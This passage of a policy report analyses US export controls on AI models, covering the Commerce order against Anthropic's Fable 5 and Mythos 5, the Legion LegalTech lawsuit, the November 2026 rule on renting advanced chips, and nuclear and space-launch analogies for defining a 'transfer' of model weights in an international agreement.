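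The text of the rules therefore favours Anthropic's customers on deemed exports, because it explicitly excludes object code. It supports them less directly on ordinary exports, because the definition doesn't mention remote use and customers have to rely on the advisory opinions. A court might defer to BIS if it found the regulation ambiguous, but courts are reluctant to defer to a new reading that contradicts what the agency has told industry for years. No court appears to have decided any of these points.

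### The free-speech objection

The free-speech argument has a statutory version and a constitutional one. The statutory version rests on the Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The amendment stops the President from using IEEPA to block trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the Export Administration Regulations lack. But section 4813(b) of the Export Control Reform Act withholds power over items that the IEEPA exemptions protect, so a challenger can raise the argument against the Bureau of Industry and Security too.

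The argument is still hard to win. Sanctions officials have applied the exemption to material that already exists, and a model generates its answers after the customer asks. The model already exists, but the customer doesn't receive it. A court would have to accept either that answers generated on demand qualify or that using a model is like importing a book.

A First Amendment challenge would be stronger for Americans than for users abroad, who generally can't claim First Amendment rights. An American customer could argue that the order cut it off from lawful information, and that Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement without a published standard for granting one. Courts are especially suspicious of such discretion by officials when speech is at stake. The government would reply that it was controlling what a hacking tool can do, and that Anthropic chose to switch off its American customers.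 But Anthropic had little choice if it could not tell which customers were American.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It had built its platform with Fable 5 and said that losing the model threatened its survival. Some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*.

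Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement while the case continued. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued in its complaint that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

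Legion is right about the classifications, but this does little to help its case, because section 744.22 also applies to items without an entry on the control list. Its stronger claim is that access is not an export. Its Administrative Procedure Act claim also has a problem, because section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts what BIS does under that statute from most of the procedure act, including the part on judicial review. Legion may therefore have to show that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers, which is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably.

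Legion also had to trace its loss to the government, because Anthropic had switched off the model. Legion argued that Anthropic had acted only under threat of enforcement. The letter covered the Canadian developers directly, so this part of the case seems sound.

Lutnick withdrew the order seven days after Legion sued. Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left to block. They sometimes let it continue if the defendant could easily do the same thing again, and Legion could argue this because Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. No ruling or dismissal appears to have become public since.

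### Checking who is a foreigner

The order made it unusually hard for Anthropic to determine which users it could serve, because both location and status mattered. An American in Paris was at a foreign destination, and a French tourist in New York was a foreign person. Only a US person inside the United States was clearly allowed access. An internet address gives a rough idea of where a user is, though people can disguise it, and it can't be used to determine citizenship.

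Checking passports wouldn't have been enough either, because permanent residents and refugees count as US persons under the EAR but usually have foreign passports or none. Anthropic would also have needed immigration records to identify them. It would have needed help from its business customers too, because when a company like Legion sends requests through the API, Anthropic deals with the company's account and may know nothing about the employee making them.

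A developer with months to prepare could probably do much of this, since banks check identities on a similar scale. Anthropic had 90 minutes, according to a note by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The firm also reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply with such an order. This could make a future shutdown narrower, but users would have to give an AI company sensitive documents before asking it a question.

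The exemption of 26 June approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation it was serving. This is a much more practical way to restrict a dangerous model, but it works only when there are few customers.

### Allied governments

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its staff fell under the same licence requirement as everyone else abroad. The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios reported uncertainty among allies who had lost a tool for defending their networks.

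Allied organisations also waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. The partners approved on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for international partners. By then the licence requirement no longer applied, so the delay came from the company's cooperation with officials, not from export law.

Five Democratic senators warned in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated 3 August, that allies might doubt whether American models would be available when needed and might turn to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise reflects investors' expectations, which are weaker evidence than customers switching. A hospital or ministry abroad that depends on one American model now has a good reason to keep a second supplier, and the US government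 can't switch off an open-weight model that the organisation runs on its own servers.

### Has BIS stated a general rule?

BIS doesn't appear to have said publicly whether API access to other models is an export. The June letters applied only to Anthropic, and the withdrawal was based on a new evaluation of the two models' risks. Lutnick did not concede that he had lacked the power. In August, the senators were still asking which legal authorities the government would use next time, and whether they would include export controls on foreigners inside the United States.

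Kessler's testimony in July suggests that BIS wants to keep export orders available as a threat. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the arrangement. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order.

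This message is slightly confusing, because Anthropic had given officials an early look at Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Other developers can reasonably conclude that cooperating lowers the risk of an export order, but not that it gives them permission to launch.

Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models, though he told the committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items it wants to control before it writes a permanent entry. Developers would then know which models worried the government, but it would still be unclear whether a foreigner who merely uses one of those models has received an export.

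## Controlling rented computing power instead of model access

A foreign company can also rent American chips and run its own model on them over the internet. The provider supplies only computing power, not model weights or answers. On 19 November 2026, five months after the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic, BIS restricted this practice for companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It did this by placing a condition on the chips, without claiming that using a computer remotely is an export.

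### Training abroad and taking the weights home

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing rents a thousand Nvidia H200 chips from a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka. The chips stay in Osaka while the laboratory uploads its code and training text, starts the training run from Beijing, and downloads the finished weights a few months later.

Before November, the only step that American law clearly treated as an export or reexport was the delivery of the chips to Osaka, and a sale to a Japanese company normally needed no licence. Under the reasoning of BIS's 2009 letter, renting them out was a service. The weights crossed a border, but they left from Japan. With ECCN 4E091 gone, BIS no longer claims authority over weights just because they were trained on American chips.

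If the data centre were in Ohio, downloading the weights would be an export from the United States but would normally need no licence.

The laboratory would have had much more trouble buying the chips. BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the chips were going to Osaka. But American export controls did not stop a data centre from renting the same chips to such a company, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

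### A condition on the chips

The new rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so selling the computing power through a reseller doesn't avoid it. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides licence applications case by case.

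In the Osaka example, the supplier needs a licence if it knows about the Beijing contract when it ships the chips. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A Singapore subsidiary of the laboratory would count as Chinese because of its parent, but a start-up founded in Singapore by a Chinese citizen would not count as Chinese if it had no Chinese parent.

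The section also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American content are often outside the EAR, but a server maker can't use that allowance here. According to Morrison Foerster, a covered American chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server, if there is knowledge of the prohibited use.

### How many chips it takes

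The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a score BIS has used to rate chips since 2023. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. The score includes bit length because most AI chips work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so speed alone would give the same chip a higher score at low precision.

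An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Under the licence-application rules on CustomsMobile, exporters add the scores of the individual chips to get an aggregate, so about 758 H200s reach the threshold of 12,000,000. The newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion such operations per second, so about 333 of them reach it.

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading laboratories. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation that brought a model under 4E091.

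The same cluster is much more useful for running a finished model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten can just hold the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights. Even if each copy needs extra chips for working memory, the cluster's 758 chips could run several dozen copies at once. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to both training and running advanced models, so it intended to cover this use too.

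TPP measures speed, so the threshold ignores how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 800 H200s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for two years stays below it and gets far more computing done. A cautious operator that serves several Chinese companies renting 300 each would add them together, because the lawyers' summaries differ on whether to do so. Wiley refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" and Morrison Foerster to "companies".

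Operators also have to add up the computing power they supply from linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running a finished one, because each site can run its own copies. The threshold is therefore likely to be better at preventing companies from training models than from running them.

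### Customers who arrive later

A data centre might buy its chips for Japanese customers and sign a contract with the Beijing laboratory a year later. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator needs a licence to start supplying the laboratory above the threshold, even though the chips haven't moved and the operator may have had no part in the original export.

This is the most aggressive part of the rule. In practice, BIS requires a licence for taking on a customer, which is almost the same as controlling the service itself. The operator could argue that it is still using the chips as before, to rent out computing power. BIS would reply that supplying a Chinese company is a different end use, and a regulation now supports this view.

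A data centre that was already serving such customers before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". This wording seems to reflect the difficulty of identifying a new transfer when the use of the chips has not changed since the rule took effect. BIS can still threaten to restrict the operator's next delivery, and most operators will need newer chips before long. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

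BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, saying they don't pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can use the same chips to rank videos and, later that day, to train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs some way to find out what its customer is running, which many customers will not want to reveal.

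### Conditions on chips sold to China

Ten months earlier, BIS had used a similar method inside China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, made it easier to get a licence to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse these applications. It now considers them case by case if the exporter accepts a list of conditions, several of which concern people who will never physically handle the chips.

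The exporter has to give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in, or have headquarters or an ultimate parent in, any of eight places:

- Belarus
- China
- Cuba
- Iran
- Macau
- North Korea
- Russia
- Venezuela

The exporter must also describe how the buyer will check its customers' identities. The buyer must not give remote access to military or military-intelligence users, or to companies on certain restricted lists.

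If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer the weights of models its customers train on them to a user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must also verify that they won't give a prohibited user remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

If a Chinese laboratory trains a model on H200s rented in Shanghai, a literal reading of the first condition would require it to get BIS's permission before publishing the weights. Publishing transfers the weights to everyone, including many people not named in any licence application. BIS may not have intended this, but it would seriously restrict laboratories that normally release their weights.

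The second condition comes close to what Lutnick tried to do with Anthropic. It can stop a Chinese cloud company from letting a military-intelligence agency use a finished chatbot, even if the agency receives only answers. BIS made this restriction a condition of supplying the chips, so it didn't have to argue that an answer from a server in Shanghai is an American export.

These promises will be hard to check. The American exporter has to vouch for what a Chinese buyer and the buyer's customers will do with their own models, possibly years after the sale. BIS could refuse the buyer more chips if it discovered a violation, but it could not get the weights back.

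### What the method can and can't reach

The November rule leaves the definition of an export unchanged. It controls the delivery or transfer of a physical product, which BIS has clear authority to do, and makes the licence depend on who will use the product over a network. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news item, inaccurately describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. Wiley thinks BIS has narrowed its old position on remote access but not entirely overturned it.

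This gives the rule a much firmer legal basis than the letter to Anthropic had, at least for new shipments. The rule is also easier to enforce, because a thousand accelerators need a lot of space and electricity and come from a few manufacturers.

The drawback is that BIS can attach the condition only to an export, and a company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia isn't exporting them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The laboratory that can't rent a thousand H200s in Osaka without a licence might therefore be able to rent them in Virginia. Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would apply even when nothing crosses a border.

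The method also depends on foreign data centres wanting American chips. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Huawei's accelerators in Shenzhen is outside it.

### Does serving a finished model count?

The rule depends much more on who receives the computing power than on whose model is running or where its users live. The table shows how it applies to several arrangements, each with 1,000 H200s outside the United States unless otherwise noted.

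| Arrangement | Likely treatment under section 744.24 |
|---|---|
| A Beijing laboratory rents the chips to train a model | Licence needed |
| The laboratory rents them to serve its model to Europeans | Licence needed |
| A Japanese company serves the laboratory's open weights to Europeans on its own account | No licence needed |
| A Chinese retailer rents them to recommend products | Exempt |
| An American developer uses them to serve its own model worldwide, including to a small firm in Shanghai | Probably no licence needed |
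| The laboratory rents the same number in Virginia | Outside the section |

The American developer's case is the hardest to classify. BIS's description of the rule does not limit it to customers who control the chips, and a company that sends requests to a model is arguably getting indirect access to computing power. The exemption for recommender systems supports this broader reading, because a recommender is a finished model and BIS would have had less need to exempt it if only training counted.

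But the small firm in Shanghai uses a tiny fraction of 758 chips. Ordinary chatbot users appear to be outside the rule altogether, because a private individual isn't a company with headquarters anywhere. The rule would probably affect a model provider only if Chinese companies sent it enough requests to keep hundreds of accelerators busy. Even then, the provider would have trouble measuring how much computing power those companies used, because one chip answers many customers at almost the same time. The rule therefore limits large-scale supply, and a developer can serve a modest number of business customers from listed countries without reaching the limit. Other rules, including sanctions and those on military users, still apply to these customers.

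### Objections, replies and the scale of the practice

Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia warned its customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

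The way the government produced the rule has also attracted criticism. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), had made a related complaint about the 2025 rule that this one replaced, saying that the government had drafted it without formally consulting companies and that the rule risked undermining American leadership.

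Supporters reply that the old arrangement made no sense. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls.

The case for controlling rented computing power is sound for training. The Beijing laboratory leaves Osaka with the same weights whether it bought the chips or rented them, and ending the contract afterwards doesn't take the weights away. The case is weaker for running a finished model, because the operator can stop that by cutting off the customer. BIS could reasonably have set a higher threshold for that use.

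Reliable figures on the practice are scarce. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, and they use trade statistics for 2026 to estimate a value of at least $11 billion. This evidence concerns smuggling and resale, and it excludes chips that companies in Malaysia bought and rented to Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, which is a better indication of the size of the rental business. Some of the delayed contracts may still go ahead.

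The effects on suppliers are easier to see, although they come partly from another provision. That provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files reports. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't deliver servers the customers have already ordered. Banks have paused lending for such projects, and some operators that had signed up Chinese customers are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips.

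SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models abroad. If they divide that work among enough unconnected operators, each operator could stay below the threshold. They could also publish the weights and let foreign companies serve the models on their own account, which needs no licence under section 744.24.

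## How arms agreements separate handing over, keeping control and providing a service

Governments had to decide what counts as handing over a dangerous technology long before AI models. Some countries host nuclear weapons they don't own, run uranium plants whose machines they can't copy, or launch satellites on rockets they never possess. Each arrangement roughly resembles a way of using an AI model abroad.

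| Arrangement | What the other country gets | What the supplier keeps | Nearest case for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear bombs on allied bases | The bombs on its soil | Control over their use | A copy run abroad under its owner's control |
| Sealed enrichment equipment | A working plant | The designs and manufacturing methods | A copy sealed in protected hardware abroad |
| A satellite launch | Its satellite in orbit | The rocket | Remote serving |

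*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Many of them discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or compare competition over AI with the Cold War arms race. The review mentions none of the arrangements in the table, so comparing them with model weights seems to be new. These parallels haven't received the criticism that the better-known ones have.

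### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, forbids the five recognised nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons" to anyone, directly or indirectly. Article II forbids the other members from receiving either. A nuclear state could therefore break the treaty by giving a foreign general the power to fire a nuclear weapon, even if the weapon never moved. But the treaty doesn't define "transfer" or "control".

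The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025). In a war, allied aircraft could carry them. People describe this as a two-key arrangement, in which the United States decides whether to use a bomb and the host can refuse to let anyone launch it from its territory. NATO argues that no transfer takes place because the United States keeps control throughout.

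In April 1967, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was still a draft, American officials told their allies that stationing US nuclear bombs on allied territory involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would no longer apply. They also said that the treaty covered only bombs and warheads, so an ally could own the aircraft that carried them.

Many other parties disagree. According to Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, they object that stationing the bombs and training allied crews already amount to a transfer, and that allies who help decide whether to use the weapons share control of them. Colangelo concludes that the arrangements are legal but finds parts of the defence weak. The host's veto and an allied pilot's ability to drop the bomb both look like some degree of control. The 1967 answer resolves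 the problem of the pilot only by treating the treaty as no longer binding in wartime, when it would matter most.

The two sides also dispute the history. NATO says that Soviet negotiators knew about the arrangements and helped to write a text that allowed them. *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, argues that the archives show only a tacit understanding that publicly challenging the American reading would hinder the deal. IEER (2000), an American research institute, says that many countries didn't know of NATO's interpretation when they signed. Hayashi, in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited*, considers acceptance of that interpretation "less solid" now than at first. Russia has since announced that it is stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Colangelo thinks the same reasoning makes this legal.

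The treaty's members are unlikely to settle the question soon. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, although the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute over Iran. Leaving "control" vague probably made the treaty easier to agree on, but governments have argued about the word for nearly 60 years.

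The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from allowing any foreign nuclear weapons to be stationed on their territory. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on allowing stationing, installation, or deployment*, even a short stay can break this rule. The treaty is much clearer than the NPT, but no NATO country has joined it.

### Who controls a copy abroad?

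Under NATO's test, an American developer that runs its own model in Dublin and keeps the key in Virginia has transferred nothing. The Irish government could cut off the electricity, much as a host country can veto a launch, but this shouldn't count as the relevant kind of control because the power to stop a model is far less dangerous than the power to use it.

The pilot's nearest counterpart is a foreign cloud company that runs the model for its own customers, as Amazon does with Claude. The developer still owns the weights and can write restrictions into the contract, but the cloud company operates the model every day. An agreement that did not define "control" would leave this common arrangement open to dispute. Negotiators also could not postpone the problem until a war, as the Americans did in 1967, because a commercial model is in use all the time.

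The comparison is weakest on custody. American airmen guard the bombs and would notice if one went missing, but a developer may have no staff at a foreign data centre. Even if it did, they wouldn't see anybody copying the weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer could go on believing it had sole control.

American bombs also have coded locks called permissive action links, and Hatz mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A key service does a similar job for encrypted weights. But unlike a bomb's lock, which protects the bomb for as long as the lock works, a key service can't stop someone who has already obtained readable weights, because they no longer need the key.

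### Enrichment plants that the buyer can't copy

An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to increase the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant built to make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operator changes how the machines are connected or runs the gas through them repeatedly. The exporting country therefore has to worry that the buyer will misuse the plant or learn enough to build another in secret.

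The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, addresses secret copying in its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). For established enrichment methods, suppliers should avoid transferring design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable. They should also seek the buyer's agreement to accept the equipment under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication of the facilities", an arrangement often called black-box supply. The buyer should still get the information it needs for regulation and safe operation, provided this doesn't reveal the know-how.

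The French operator of the Georges Besse II plant at Tricastin, in southern France, runs the plant's centrifuges without access to the technology inside them. The centrifuges come from Enrichment Technology Company, which the operator owns jointly with URENCO, the company from which Khan stole his blueprints. A 2005 treaty between France and URENCO's three home governments, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, made the arrangement possible. France already had nuclear weapons, so the plant is better evidence that supplying sealed machines is commercially workable than that it stops countries getting the bomb.

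Sealing the equipment doesn't stop the buyer from misusing it, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group adds other conditions. Suppliers should seek a binding promise that the plant won't enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and should try to design the plant so that it can't. The buyer must accept international inspections and get the supplier's consent before transferring the plant or another of the same type derived from it.

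The closest case for weights is a model running in a foreign company's protected hardware, where the host can sell the model's answers but can't read the weights. The host could still ask the model for help with a cyberattack, so the developer would also need to limit use. The developer could put its safety filters inside the protected hardware, where the host couldn't switch them off without changing the software that the key service checks.

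Sharing information with regulators would be harder for an AI model than for a centrifuge plant. A host government might reasonably want to test a model before people in its country rely on it. Asking the model ordinary questions would rarely reveal any of its weights. But if the tests returned values computed inside the model, the regulator could use them to reconstruct the weights one column at a time.

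A sealed centrifuge is a poor comparison for hosted model weights once somebody breaks the seal. A buyer who cuts open a centrifuge gets a broken machine and some useful clues, but still needs special materials, precise manufacturing and a lot of practice to build another. A host that extracts the weights can copy them without any of these. A seal that only slows the buyer down can therefore still be valuable on a centrifuge, but a single failure to protect the weights is enough to lose control of a model.

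AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national access to AI, makes a similar point about encryption. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000, after the knowledge spread through publications and open-source software.

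*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares enrichment with a different part of AI, the hardware. It likens a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because both are physical equipment that governments can monitor. It finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. That is right about published weights. Sealed supply is not a parallel either, because it is useful only while the owner has kept the weights secret.

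### Launching another country's satellite

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit is very similar to one that can carry a warhead to another continent. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) therefore lists space launch vehicles alongside ballistic missiles in Category I, the items its members are most reluctant to export. In January 2025 the United States made its policy more flexible for certain partners, according to Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance* (2025). The new policy still excluded complete factories that would let a partner build such rockets on its own.

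A launch company puts a customer's satellite into orbit without handing over the rocket. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) controls transfers of listed equipment, software and technology. Selling a launch does not in itself transfer the rocket, but giving the customer technical help with building one could be a transfer of technology.

A customer that received a rocket would face much stricter terms. Under the American text of the 1993 guidelines, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the recipient may not pass on the items, their "replicas" or their "derivatives" without US consent. Those words would suit model weights fairly well, since they would cover copies and fine-tuned versions.

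Launches can also expose the customer's technology, and the advice exchanged around a launch can be more sensitive than the launch itself. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after lift-off. The satellite's maker, Loral, led a review of the failure, and the findings reached China without an export licence. Pentagon officials worried that the advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable, and Loral settled the case with the US government in 2002.

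American companies now often have to write a plan for preventing such leaks. DTSA's *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021) requires them to explain how they will withhold information that a foreign country could use to improve its spacecraft, missiles or launchers. An AI developer could make Loral's mistake if it served a model to a foreign laboratory and its engineers also helped the laboratory fix its own training run, because the laboratory would keep what it learned from them.

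The UK government's *Agreement in the form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020) sets detailed physical safeguards for American rockets launched from Britain and for American satellites launched there on other countries' rockets. Britain must provide "segregated areas" that only people authorised by the US government may enter, and those people must be able to monitor the equipment without interruption. Nobody on the British side may take possession of the equipment unless the two governments agree. After a failed launch, any recovered debris identified as American goes to the United States or another agreed place.

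These safeguards are a better model for storing weights abroad than for remote serving. A segregated area is much like the "vault within a vault" that Microsoft considered for the Emirates, and it would give the weights a custodian, which most foreign copies lack. But a satellite leaves the launch site within weeks or months, whereas a developer might keep weights in a data centre for years and would have to guard them throughout.

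Remote serving is closer to the launch, because the user gets the benefit of the model without receiving it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, section 734.18 of the EAR, lists launching a spacecraft, rocket, payload "or other item into space". This rule is about where the item goes, so it doesn't establish that services in general are not exports. An American company that ships a satellite to a foreign launch site still exports it. But launch companies have a clear answer in the regulations. The same section contains the exclusion for encrypted files but has no equivalent for a served model's answers, so AI developers have to rely on old advisory letters.

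### From a few launches to millions of users

Companies worldwide carry out only a few hundred orbital launches a year. Officials can examine the customer and the payload months in advance, and a mistake normally involves one satellite. A popular AI model has millions of users who expect an answer within seconds, so nobody could review each request that way.

The customer also learns more from a model than from a rocket launch. A satellite operator can buy launches for decades without learning how to build an engine, but a laboratory can use a model's answers to train its own model (distillation), and some answers contain controlled technology.

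*Sovereign by necessity* compares access to advanced AI with satellite navigation, which is closer to it in number of users. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Although users received only a signal, they still depended on the American government. Europe, Russia and China responded by spending tens of billions of dollars in total on their own satellite systems. The paper predicts that control over AI models will encourage similar duplication, even among allies.

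An AI provider can be much more selective about whom it serves than a satellite operator can. A civilian GPS satellite broadcasts the same signal to everyone below it and receives nothing back, while a model provider gets a separate request from each customer and can refuse any of them. It can refuse customers fairly only if it knows who they are, and in June 2026 Anthropic did not know who its customers were.

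## Whether an AI agreement should count remote serving as transfer

Researchers have published several proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI. Most focus on chips and large training runs, with much less on where a finished model's weights may go or who may use the model from abroad. Negotiators who wanted to restrict the spread of models would have to define "transfer" themselves. Their hardest decision would be whether an American company transfers a model when it uses the model to answer a question from a user in Brazil.

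### What the published drafts contain

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require international monitoring of any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States and China would lead the treaty body. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, still describes fifteen articles.

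Under Article VI, no member "sells or transfers AI chips or AI chip manufacturing equipment" unless the treaty's technical body authorises and tracks the transaction. The body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. No article sets an equivalent rule for weights, so a member could send an existing model to a laboratory in a non-member state without breaking Article VI, though it might breach a general duty not to permit activities that "materially advance" superintelligence.

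The omission made some sense in 2025. MIRI wanted to stop people from creating new models, and estimated that 50 to 100 existing ones had passed the training limit. Many had public weights, so MIRI considered their use impossible to prevent and restricted only large amounts of further training. It also thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. MIRI acknowledged that if a model were dangerous merely to run, governments would also have to control its use, with "more invasive measures". Models have improved a great deal since, so negotiators today shouldn't copy the omission.

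MIRI's draft would require some weights to cross borders. Members must, on request, give the technical body copies of models from monitored training runs, including the finished model. Other members get no access to a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. An agreement that restricted transfers of weights would therefore need an exception for its inspectors, who would need very good security.

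Access from abroad comes up only in the notes to Article VI. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring. Under the notes, members could also go further and ban them from renting chips or "accessing AI models via APIs". MIRI thus treats API access separately from the rules on transfer.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives weights a larger role. It proposes limiting the spread of models that could automate banned AI research, as a "second line of defense" behind limits on the models that chips may run. Its rationale is that a group would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. But a customer could do the research without either by using a remotely served model whose provider didn't check for such use.

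*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) separates access from possession most clearly. It describes a hypothetical project in which the United States and its allies train models together. The participating states could use a finished model through a central API, or licensed organisations in those states could receive the weights.

An earlier draft from 2023, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, lists "development, deployment, transfer, possession" as separate things that members must prohibit for dangerous systems. Under that wording, a company that serves a banned model to foreigners is deploying it, so nobody has to decide whether it has also transferred it. But if an agreement allows a model at home and restricts it abroad, its members do have to decide whether remote serving counts as transfer.

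### Three definitions and seven cases

An agreement could define transfer in one of three ways:

- Possession: a transfer occurs when a readable copy of the weights reaches another party.
- Control: a transfer occurs when another party can copy, alter or run the model without the owner's consent.
- Access: a transfer occurs when another party can use the model.

"Another party" means any foreign person, company or government other than the owner. Treaties use "Party" for a member state, so a real text would need a different word. The control definition depends on what would happen if the owner objected. A foreign laboratory that receives a copy under a licence has control, even though the owner consented, because it could keep running the model after the owner withdrew consent.

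| Case | Possession | Control | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
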